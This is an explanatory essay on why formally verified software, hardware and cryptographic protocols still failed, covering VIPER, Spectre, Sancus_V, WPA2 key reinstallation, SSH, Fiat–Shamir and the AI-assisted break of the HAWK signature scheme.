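The worst fault in IronFleet's tools was in the program that managed the verification. If the prover crashed, this program failed to detect the error message and reported success, even for code that asserted something obviously false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its files mixed 32-bit and 64-bit versions. The part of the tools that checks proofs can also have faults.

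The libcrux dispute also turned to specifications. In his response of 12 February, Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic Software replied with three errors in the formal material about ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers:

- *A wrong constant.* The specification of decompression used a rounding constant that belongs to compression. For values compressed to a single bit, decompressing 0 gave 832 instead of 0.
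- *A missing step.* The specification of encryption added numbers in two incompatible forms, because it left out the transformation that converts one form into the other.
- *A false lemma.* One step of a proof stated that certain values fit into a single bit, although they range from 0 to 4,095.

In all three cases, the running code was right but the formal statement was wrong. Nobody noticed because the project's default settings accepted the proofs in the relevant modules without checking them, though the documentation listed those modules as verified. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code whose proofs are checked at 58.4%.

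In the Cryspen case, the definition was wrong and the code disagreed with it, so no valid proof could have shown that the code met the definition, and a real attempt would have exposed the error. Symbolic Software argues instead that completing and checking every proof would only have proved the code correct against the wrong definition. A wrong specification is most dangerous when the code contains the same mistake, because the proof then succeeds.

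The fourth error Kobeissi reported in the formal material could have been more harmful. A wrong description of multiplication made some axioms in the ML-DSA proofs false. A prover can derive false statements from false axioms, so it might accept a proof that faulty code is correct.

None of the thirteen reports shows a wrong result from code with a completed and checked proof, so Bhargavan's claim holds in that narrow sense. But less code had such a proof than Cryspen's documentation suggested, and customers could not easily discover this. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they documented what was verified and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

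### How the proved parts fared

Proved code has a much better record than the code around it. Fonseca and colleagues searched verified systems for errors in the protocols that keep servers consistent, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one of these in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

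They attribute the difference to redundancy. Ordinary code fails if its programmer makes one mistake, but verified code can break a proved property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching one. The connecting code lacks this second check.

Yang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence, because they tested all the compilers in the same way. Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster. It found bugs there in every other compiler, but none in CompCert, even after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong output. The tests did not cover floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

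seL4 has the longest record. Its developers report no functional defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, although the kernel has been in use for more than a decade. This is their own count, and a functional defect here means a departure from the specification. It would not include cases where the specification itself differed from what users wanted.

Bhargavan reports a similar pattern for HACL*, an older verified library that he worked on and that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often.

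The lean-zip experiment found no memory faults in the verified code, but this is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it seems. Lean itself prevents most memory faults, and the unverified archive reader had none of its own either. The tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong results. The theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original would hold even for a program that stored every file unchanged. It also doesn't cover archives the program didn't create, which are the ones an attacker would use.

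The correct protocol was little help to a Verdi user who lost data, and attackers can target the weakest part of a system. Calling a whole product "verified" is therefore misleading when the proof covers only part of it. The proofs still saved the people who build and check these systems a lot of work, because most of the remaining bugs were in a small amount of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for only the unverified parts and their boundary with the verified code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

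Until recently, proofs about programs were rare because they took experts years, but AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that readers now need to ask more carefully what a proof covers. When verified systems were few, other researchers examined them closely and built on them, so people could assume that the proved properties were worth having. There is now too much verified software for that. Keles wants people to stop calling software "verified" and to state which properties of which part have been proved.

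Claude's proofs are about the libraries' compiled code, so compiler bugs like those Csmith found cannot invalidate them. Keles points out that the trusted base is still large, because the proofs depend on a model of how the processor executes instructions and how Linux runs a program.

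## Why did proofs about hardware miss real attacks?

Engineers can try to prove that a processor and its software are correct, but such a proof applies to a model of the chip. A physical chip always does things that its model leaves out. For example, some operations take longer than others, and an attacker who times them can learn from the difference.

### What had been proved about VIPER

VIPER is a 32-bit microprocessor that John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed in the 1980s at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. They intended it for aircraft, nuclear power plants and other systems where a design error could kill people. To make it easier to analyse, they gave it few instructions and no interrupts, the signals that make a processor break off its current work. It also stops whenever it detects an error.

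Advertisements promised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Avra Cohn, who carried out the machine-checked proofs at the University of Cambridge, objected to such claims in 1989. As Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explained, the word "verified" means little unless it comes with the levels of description that the proof connects. VIPER had four:

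- *The top level* lists how each instruction changes the memory and the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use.
- *The major-state machine* divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory.
- *The block model* describes the main components, including the arithmetic unit, and partly consists of a drawing.
- *The gate level* is the detailed circuit design from which the manufacturers made the chips.

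A full proof would have connected the top level to the gate level. NASA commissioned Computational Logic, an American firm that was developing its own verified processor, to review how far the work had got. The table summarizes the findings in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991).

| Levels compared | Work done | What was missing |
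|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Complete machine-checked proof | Any treatment of arithmetic |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked analysis of the block model | Proof that the results match the top level |
| Block model and gate level | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns cover every case |

Cullyer first compared the top level with the major-state machine by hand. When Cohn repeated the work with HOL, a program for building and checking proofs, she found that the major-state machine wrongly looked for illegal instructions in the old contents of the instruction register instead of in the instruction it had just fetched. She corrected the model and completed the proof, which took six months and more than a million steps of inference. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) describes this work. However,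 both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not cover what the symbol stood for, so it would have succeeded even if VIPER could not add.

The block model describes arithmetic, and Cohn worked out what each instruction does in it, but nobody finished proving that the results agree with the top level. For addition, the top level extends both numbers to 33 bits, adds them to get 34 bits, and keeps the lowest 32. The block model adds the 32-bit numbers directly and keeps the lowest 32 of 33 bits. These methods clearly give the same answer, but agreement was much less obvious for some other operations, and HOL had no library of facts about bit strings for proving it.

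Cohn also had to turn the drawing into formulas, and in her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines. The faulty model produced plausible results, and she noticed the mistake only during a later, unsystematic inspection.

RSRE used a shortcut when it simulated the gates to compare them with the block model. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test can cover both values of the other input. This method is equivalent to testing every input only if the chosen patterns cover every input, and RSRE never proved that they did. It also tested the 32-bit arithmetic unit only in 4-bit slices. In his foreword to the NASA report, Kershaw says that RSRE repeated the low-level work in 1989 with a better method and confirmed most of a newer version of the chip. He also accepts that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

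### Behaviour that the specification left out

A complete chain of proofs would still have missed some of VIPER's behaviour. The top-level specification covers only the normal execution of instructions. It omits what happens when an operator resets the chip, or when the chip stops because the memory has failed to respond in time. Cohn had to assume that neither event occurred. Brock and Hunt point out that several of the omitted behaviours are critical for safety. Engineers building a reactor controller, for example, would want to know that the chip restarts in a sensible state, but no proof against this specification could establish that.

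Cohn argued that some of the gap can never close, because a proof compares two formal descriptions and cannot cover the designers' intentions or the physical chip. She found errors in two of VIPER's models that the designers had not intended and that the finished chips did not contain, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. That was lucky, but it also means that a correct model would not have ensured a correct chip. Cohn stressed that she was no expert on reliability, but guessed that using a design verified at such an abstract level did not yet make a very hazardous system significantly safer.

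Charter Technologies, a small firm that sold tools for VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in January 1991, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the ministry contested the case and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. Randell (1990) reports in *User threatens court action over MoD chip* that an Australian firm building a railway signalling system with VIPER had threatened similar action about six months earlier.

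In 1988 the ministry told Parliament that it expected to use VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). By May 1991 none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used the chip, although it still considered VIPER the best design available (Hansard, 1991). The dispute over the proof only partly explains VIPER's poor sales. MacKenzie notes that the chip was too slow and simple for many uses, and that customers preferred processors they already knew.

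He also reports that nobody had found a bug in the chips themselves. The sellers had overstated what the proof covered, but there is no evidence that VIPER's design was unsafe.

### How processors leaked secrets while following their specification

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that together affected most computers then in use. Both exploit a technique that makes processors faster. Reading from main memory is slow, so a processor that is waiting for data guesses what the program will do next and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. The registers and memory then look as if the extra work had never happened.

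The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data. A later read takes around a nanosecond if the data is in the cache, and closer to a hundred if not. If the processor used a secret while working ahead, the secret may have determined which data it brought into the cache, so an attacker can infer the secret by timing later reads. In Meltdown, the processor briefly used data that the running program had no permission to read. In Spectre, the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly while it runs another program, causing that program to handle its own secrets in a way its programmer never intended.

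Such a processor can still meet its published instruction-level description, because that description covers the contents of registers and memory but not the time each step takes. As HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity microarchitectures as root of trust* explains, a design without bugs may therefore still leak through timing. The problem is easier to see in the usual formal definition of secrecy. A program p keeps its secret if, for any two possible secrets s and s′,

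O(p, s) = O(p, s′),

where O(p, s) is everything an attacker can observe when p runs with secret s. If O contains only the attacker's own registers and memory, a processor vulnerable to Spectre can satisfy this equation. If O also contains the time that later reads take, the same processor may violate it. The choice of O is part of the threat model, and a proof checker has no way of knowing whether it is complete.

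Proofs of isolation could therefore still show that one program never receives another program's data, but not that it cannot work the data out. seL4's confidentiality theorem, for example, does not cover timing channels. *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors*, by Busi, Noorman and colleagues, lists several kinds of hardware protection that such attacks have broken or seriously weakened, including the separation between an operating system and ordinary programs.

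Even cryptographic programmers who had taken timing into account were affected. They already avoided letting a secret decide which instructions run or which addresses the program reads, but they considered only the paths a program can actually take. A processor that guesses wrongly can briefly follow others. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of software defences against Spectre, developers of verification tools now have to reason about such processor details, and researchers have looked for new formal foundations to rebuild their guarantees.

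### Adding timing to the model

One such foundation is a leakage model, also called a leakage contract. It lists what each instruction may reveal to an attacker, so programmers don't need to know how the processor works inside. A simple contract might list the address of every memory access and the direction of every branch. For a processor that works ahead by guessing, the contract can also include addresses the processor accesses after a wrong guess.

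The proof then splits into two parts. Let C(p, s) be the information that the contract allows program p to reveal when it runs with secret s. The programmer proves that C(p, s) = C(p, s′), so that the permitted leaks don't depend on the secret. The hardware designer proves for every program that

if C(p, s) = C(p, s′), then O(p, s) = O(p, s′).

Together, the two results give the secrecy property for that program on that processor.

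Suppose a chip takes longer to divide large numbers than small ones, and its contract doesn't mention division. The hardware proof fails, because two runs with the same permitted leaks can take different amounts of time. The designer can make every division take equally long, or add the divided numbers to the contract's permitted leaks. With those leaks permitted, the hardware proof may succeed, but programmers must keep secrets out of every division. A chip could easily satisfy a contract that permitted every leak, but that contract would be useless to programmers.

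In 2023 the developers of a tool called LeaVe used it to prove that three open-source processors satisfy stated leakage contracts. These processors are far simpler than the ones in a laptop or a server. The designs of most commercial processors are secret, so outsiders usually have to test the chips instead, by running automatically generated programs and looking for leaks that the contract doesn't allow. This testing has found both new weaknesses and faults in existing defences, but it can't show that none remain.

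Even a complete proof covers only the observations in O. If O includes timing but not the chip's power draw, the theorem does not cover an attacker who can measure power.

### Attacks on two designs with security proofs

A model that includes timing can also differ from the chip. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) looked for such differences in VRASED and Sancus_V, two security architectures for small, cheap processors. VRASED lets a distant computer check which software a device is running. Sancus_V protects enclaves, which are areas of a processor that keep their code and data separate from all other software. Van Bulck and Piessens had co-written the paper that proved Sancus_V secure.

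Sancus_V adds interrupts to an older design, Sancus. A processor normally finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so the delay can reveal how long that instruction took, and therefore which instruction the enclave was executing. The designers of Sancus_V wrote one formal model with interrupts and one without. The definitions took about 35 pages, according to slides on the website of PAVeTrust, an event at a 2024 formal methods conference in Milan. The designers then proved on paper that any attack possible in the model with interrupts is also possible in the one without, so interrupts give an attacker nothing new.

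Bognar and colleagues compared the models of both architectures with the published hardware designs and wrote programs to exploit the differences. They ran these on simulations that reproduce the processors clock cycle by clock cycle. The same PAVeTrust slides put the total at more than 16 mismatches and omissions. The researchers trace them to three causes:

- *Mismatches between the implementation and the model.* The hardware does something different from what the model describes.
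- *Missing attacker capabilities.* A real attacker can do something that the attacker in the model cannot.
- *Deductive errors.* The reasoning itself contains a mistake.

Every attack violated a property the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors. Another used a new side channel through devices that access memory directly.

Bognar and colleagues published fixes for individual flaws but warn that these do not remove the causes and cannot rule out further vulnerabilities. Several later architectures reuse VRASED's code and base their security arguments on it, so they may have inherited its flaws. The researchers confirmed one attack on one of these architectures, APEX, but tested most of their attacks only on VRASED.

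They conclude that formal methods alone can never guarantee the security of a real system, and recommend examining both the proof and the gap between the model and the system. They see attack research as a different kind of evidence because it tests the real system. They also automated their attacks so developers can check whether a fix works and whether a later change undoes it.

Checking that a chip matches its model matters more for security than for preventing accidents. Suppose a chip departs from its model in one situation in a billion. A device that meets situations at random in ordinary use would rarely be affected, but an attacker who discovers that situation can bring it about every time. Attackers have little reason to spend time on behaviour that a proof has ruled out, so they search where the model is wrong or incomplete, and a published list of assumptions can help them decide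 where to look. Gruss's *Every Threat Model is Wrong* gives the example of cryptographic software whose threat model makes assumptions about the cipher, the mathematics and the correctness of the code, but leaves out side channels.

Later work on Sancus_V tried to close the gap by building the model from the hardware. A tool called ALVIE sends a processor many sequences of inputs, observes the responses, and builds a formal model that fits them. This avoids the mistakes people make when they describe a chip by hand, but the model covers only the types of input the researchers chose.

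In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues later found two more implementation bugs in Sancus_V and a flaw in its original formal model. Making the hardware match that model more closely could not have removed the flaw.

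## How were cryptographic protocols with security proofs broken?

A security theorem needs formal definitions of both the attacker and the system, and cryptographers have proved such theorems since the early 1980s. With a few exceptions, they cannot prove outright that a scheme is secure, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind modern cryptography are hard. Instead, they prove a reduction, which is a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme, within a stated threat model, into a solution to a problem that experts believe is too hard to solve.

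### How a reduction works

Counter mode, a common way of encrypting messages, gives an example. It uses a block cipher such as AES, which combines a secret key with an input to produce a number that looks random. The sender feeds the cipher the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds each output to one piece of the message. The receiver has the same key, so she can compute the same outputs and subtract them.

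In the threat model, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, sees the encryption of one of them, and guesses which one it was. Suppose some attacker guessed correctly 60% of the time. Anyone could then use that attacker to test a sealed box that contains either the cipher with a secret key or a source of truly random numbers. They would encrypt one of the two messages with the box's outputs and let the attacker guess. Truly random numbers hide a message perfectly, so with those in the box the attacker would be right only half the time. After enough repetitions, the success rate would reveal what was in the box. In symbols,

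Pr[attacker guesses correctly] ≤ 1/2 + δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the cipher and random numbers that anyone with about the same computing time can detect. Cryptographers have looked for such a difference in AES for more than two decades without finding a usable one, so they believe that δ is tiny.

The argument covers every attacker in the model, including those with methods nobody has invented yet. But it holds only if the sender never uses a counter value twice with the same key. If two messages share counter values, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other, and the random numbers cancel out. The argument also assumes that the attacker sees only ciphertexts and that AES is as secure as people believe.

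### Attackers and behaviour outside the model

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two computers prove their identities to each other by exchanging encrypted random numbers. Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed it in 1989 using a logic that derives what each participant may believe after each message. They derived the beliefs that the designers wanted both participants to reach. They also stated that the logic did not deal with untrustworthy participants.

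Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that a dishonest member of the network could defeat the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol. If Alice starts a conversation with that member, the member can use it to impersonate Alice to Bob without breaking a cipher or stealing a key. Assuming that all members were honest was more natural in 1978, when the protocol was published and few people had access to a computer network. Nobody noticed the problem for 17 years.

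Lowe corrected the protocol by adding the responder's name to one message. He then checked the new version with FDR, a program that searches every state of a small model. The model had one honest initiator, one honest responder and an attacker. Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would also have appeared in this model.

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 failed because of a gap between two proofs. When a device joins a network, it uses a four-message handshake with the access point to agree on a fresh key, then encrypts its data with that key. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret. A separate proof covered the encryption, and for more than a decade nobody found an attack other than guessing passwords.

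In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens reported that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets the counter to its starting value, so the device encrypts new data with old counter values. Both theorems remained true, since the key stayed secret and the encryption was secure as long as no counter value repeated. But the handshake proof did not model how often a device installs the key, and the encryption proof assumed that something else would keep the counter from repeating.

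Vendors patched their devices, but there was no formal argument that the patches worked until *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* gave one in 2020. The analysis took one person about a year, on a standard of more than 3,000 pages. Its model lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The 2017 attacks appear in the model without the patches, and the researchers proved that the keys stay secret once the patches are added. This is good evidence that the patches work, but weaker evidence that a modeller would have found the problem beforehand, since the researchers knew from the attacks what their model had to include. In 2021 Vanhoef published further design flaws in the way Wi-Fi splits and combines data.

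Security proofs for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control remote computers, left out the order in which a receiver processes a packet. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre found a weakness in SSH's encryption in 2002, proposed several repaired versions, and proved them secure. In their model, the attacker hands the receiver a complete encrypted packet, which the receiver accepts or rejects. A real SSH receiver gets its data in pieces. It has to decrypt the length field at the start of a packet to know how much more data to wait for, and it can't check whether the packet is genuine until the rest arrives. How long it waits therefore depends on decrypted data that it hasn't checked.

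Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed in 2009 that an attacker could learn part of a message by observing this behaviour. Against OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH implementation, they recovered 32 bits of a chosen block of text with probability 2^(−18), or about one in 262,000. A failed attempt normally breaks the connection, which limited the practical danger. But the attack also worked against one of the repaired versions of the protocol, which had a security proof.

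In 2010, Paterson and Watson published a revised model in which the attacker can deliver data piece by piece and watch how the receiver reacts. They proved that SSH with counter mode is secure in this model. Counter mode had also been secure in the original model and had resisted the 2009 attack. Since the version that the attack could break was also secure in the original model, the proofs in that model would not have helped administrators choose between the two.

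### Treating a hash function as random

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string that looks random. Many security proofs assume the string is truly random, as if everyone looked it up in an enormous shared table filled in by coin tosses. Cryptographers call this the random oracle model. No real hash function meets this assumption, because each one is a short public program.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation depends heavily on this idealization. Suppose a server wants to convince a customer that it ran a program correctly. In the interactive version, the customer asks random questions, and a server that lied about the result will almost certainly fail to answer one of them. In the Fiat–Shamir version, the server computes each question by hashing everything it has written so far, and anyone can check the finished proof later. In the random oracle model, a dishonest server can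 only keep trying until it gets questions it can answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−100), the chance that any of 2^60 attempts succeeds is at most 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion.

A real hash function can be included in the program that the server claims to have run, so that program can compute the questions too. This is impossible in the model, because no program can contain an infinite table of coin tosses. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi had shown in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random table but insecure with every real hash function. Their examples were artificial, and they disagreed about what the result implied, so their paper ends with three separate conclusions.

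In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a widely studied proof system used in practice. For every choice of hash function, they constructed a program and a proof, which the system accepts, of a false statement about the program's output. They also showed that any program can be replaced by one that always produces the same output, but for which a dishonest server can "prove" a different output. A customer would therefore have to examine how a program is written, not only what it computes. In *How to prove more false statements* (2026), Fenzi contrasts this with earlier counterexamples, which researchers had designed to fail. Fenzi also extends the limitations to another common format for describing computations.

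Matthew Green, a cryptographer, explains in *How to prove false statements, part 2* (2025) that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world. The system Khovratovich and colleagues attacked is an example, but it doesn't show that every proof in the random oracle model is worthless. Their attack relied on the attacker being able to choose the program that the proof was about. It doesn't affect several standard digital signatures that also come from the Fiat–Shamir transformation, because a signer proves only that she knows a particular secret number.

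### Hard problems that turn out easier

A correct reduction with a realistic model can still lose its value if someone solves the hard problem. This happened on a large scale in complexity theory in October 2026. Many results in the field rely on the hardness of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Impagliazzo and Paturi's Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c·n) steps, for some constant c > 0. A stronger version was that, for variants with longer conditions, no algorithm is much faster than trying every setting.

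OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm that takes roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks to zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(c·n) however small c is. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. A computer checked proofs of both results.

Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the consequences for other theorems. One theorem is about checking whether any two of n lists of zeros and ones never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons, or half a trillion for a million lists. Theorists had proved that if the strong hypothesis is true and the lists are long enough, no algorithm can reduce the exponent below 2. The proof is still correct,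 but the hypothesis is now known to be false. As Fortnow points out, this doesn't make the conclusion false. A much faster algorithm may or may not exist, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to think that it doesn't.

The hypothesis had never had much mathematical support. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the same blog, includes a two-year-old list of reasons for believing similar conjectures. For 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, the main reason is that many people have looked for a much faster algorithm and failed. The blogger calls this worth noting, but not mathematical evidence. The case for P ≠ NP is better, because a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast algorithms for all the others.

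None of this makes 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. Even with C = 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 97% of n. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a limit far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. A cryptographic scheme that relied on a 3-SAT problem with a few thousand variables would be as safe as before, although its designers could no longer cite the hypothesis.

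### HAWK's theorem and HAWK's key sizes

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, failed in the opposite way. Attacks on it still take exponential time, but they turned out to need far less computation than expected at the key sizes its designers proposed. The designers had submitted it to the US standards institute NIST, which was looking for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. NIST started with 40 candidates in 2023, and HAWK was one of the nine that reached the third round in May 2026.

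The security of the signature scheme HAWK rests on two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) proves by a reduction that anyone who can forge a signature can also solve the first problem, omSVP, which roughly means finding one more short vector in a lattice after seeing many others. Recovering the secret key means solving the second problem, smLIP, which is to work out how a disguised lattice maps onto a simple one. There was no proof that smLIP is hard, and the designers used experiments and known attacks to estimate how much computation solving it would take.

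The reduction already had problems in 2024, when Luo and colleagues used a symmetry of the lattice to solve omSVP as the designers had first defined it. The designers changed the definition to exclude this solution. They also acknowledged that omSVP can be solved efficiently at HAWK's actual key sizes, and that they had decided against the larger keys that would avoid this. At those sizes, the theorem shows only that a forger could solve a problem that is already easy, so it puts no lower limit on the computation needed to forge a signature. Bos and colleagues openly said that the reduction was meant to give confidence in the overall design, and that their study of attacks was meant to give confidence in the key sizes.

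Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that knowing a further symmetry of the lattice would roughly halve the bits of security against key recovery, but they didn't know how to find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis describe the result and recover, in a few hours on one server, a complete key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target.

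The table shows how each part of HAWK's security argument fared.

| Claim | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A forger could solve omSVP | Proof | Still valid, but uninformative at HAWK's key sizes |
| Recovering a HAWK-512 key takes about 2^150 operations | Experiments and known attacks | At most 2^108 |
| Recovering a HAWK-1024 key takes about 2^288 operations | Experiments and known attacks | At most 2^182 |
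| Recovering a key takes exponential time | No known faster attack | Unchanged |

Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so the attack was impractical even against HAWK-512, but the designers had promised a higher level of security. They withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement and explained on *Hawk*, the scheme's website, that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that this design was less secure than they had hoped, but that the underlying mathematics had not failed. That is a fair description of smLIP, though it would not fit SIKE, an earlier candidate that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

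HAWK also had a weakness unrelated to hard problems. Its designers, citing other researchers' analysis, had claimed that it meets several security requirements beyond resistance to forgery, some of which must hold even when the attacker chooses a public key. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that this claim is false for the scheme as specified, because the verification program hardly checks whether a key is valid.

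NIST had recognized the main risk with HAWK. A participant in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a discussion on NIST's public mailing list, quotes it as calling the scheme's security assumptions "relatively novel" and in need of a more complete understanding. Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the same concern applies more widely. He thinks too few people have worked on any of the handful of mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography, even the old ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The attack on HAWK combined tools experts already knew, and Ducas says that a person reached similar results later the same week. Two years of expert review was therefore weaker evidence of security than it seemed. If AI makes this kind of search easy, a problem that survives it will deserve more trust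 than one that only a few specialists have examined.

### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes had questioned the value of such proofs long before these cases. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, they objected to the name. A reduction proves that one task is at least roughly as hard as another, but customers take "provable security" to mean that the product has been proved secure. Koblitz and Menezes preferred the term "reductionist security argument". They also discussed schemes whose written proofs were mistaken.

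Koblitz and Menezes's most technical objection concerns loose reductions. Suppose the best way to solve the hard problem takes 2^112 operations, and the reduction turns a forger into a solver that needs 2^30 times as much work. The proof then rules out only forgeries that take fewer than 2^82 operations. Designers could compensate with larger keys, but they often choose key sizes as if the reduction were tight. Koblitz and Menezes also pointed to two nearly identical RSA signature schemes. The standard scheme has a loose proof, but a version that adds one random bit to each signature has a tight one. They found it hard to believe that one bit makes a real difference to security. If it doesn't, the looseness comes from the proof and has little to do with how hard the signatures are to forge.

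Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their article rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. Katz and Lindell defend security proofs more calmly in their textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. They agree that a proof doesn't guarantee security in the real world. A proof is still useful because it narrows the search for weaknesses. To break a scheme with a correct proof, an attacker has to find a difference between the definition and reality or show that an assumption is false, and reviewers can look in the same places.

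The attacks on Wi-Fi and SSH support this defence up to a point. Both attacks exploited behaviour that the models had left out, and researchers could extend the models and prove the repaired protocols secure. But the proofs had not led anyone to the gaps. The handshake proof was 12 years old when Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack, and a reader would have needed to know the standard very well to see what was missing. HAWK fits Koblitz and Menezes's criticism better, since its theorem gave no assurance at the key sizes people would have used. But its designers disclosed this, and anyone who read their document would have known to examine the key sizes instead.

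Proofs seem to help most while a design can still change. The engineers who maintained earlier versions of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, mostly published a design, waited for attacks and then patched it. For TLS 1.3, which went through 28 drafts before its publication in August 2018, they invited researchers to analyse the drafts. Several teams did so, using handwritten proofs and automated tools. In 2016, Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe modelled a proposed feature that lets a client identify itself late in a connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client if the feature was combined with resumed sessions, and the engineers changed the design before anyone depended on it.

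TLS 1.3 has had fewer serious problems than its predecessors. The proofs are only part of the reason, because its designers also removed many old algorithms and options that attackers had exploited for years.

The first attack on the finished TLS 1.3 standard came in 2019. TLS 1.3 lets two devices identify each other with a secret key agreed on beforehand, without certificates. Drucker and Gueron noticed that the existing proofs did not cover a device that uses the same key both as a client and as a server. Such a device could connect to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. Ordinary web browsing doesn't use keys of this kind, so few people were at risk. TLS 1.3 did not require the two sides to state their identities in this mode, a flaw close to the one Lowe had found in 1995.

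## Can the proof or the program that checks it be wrong?

The proofs about Wi-Fi, SSH and HAWK were valid, and the problems came from what they assumed or left out. Sometimes the proof itself contains a mistake, and cryptographic proofs are especially prone to this because they are so complex. Unruh observes in *Post-Quantum Verification of Fujisaki-Okamoto* that a small mistake can be hard to notice and still invalidate the whole proof.

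### A broken standard and a missing step

OCB2 is a method for both encrypting a message and protecting it against tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. OCB2 cuts a message into blocks and encrypts each one with a block cipher such as AES. It also combines each block with a secret mask, sometimes only before encryption and sometimes both before and after. Rogaway proved that this masking is secure as long as nobody applies both forms to the same input. He knew the condition was necessary but overlooked that OCB2 can violate it when a receiver decrypts an altered message.

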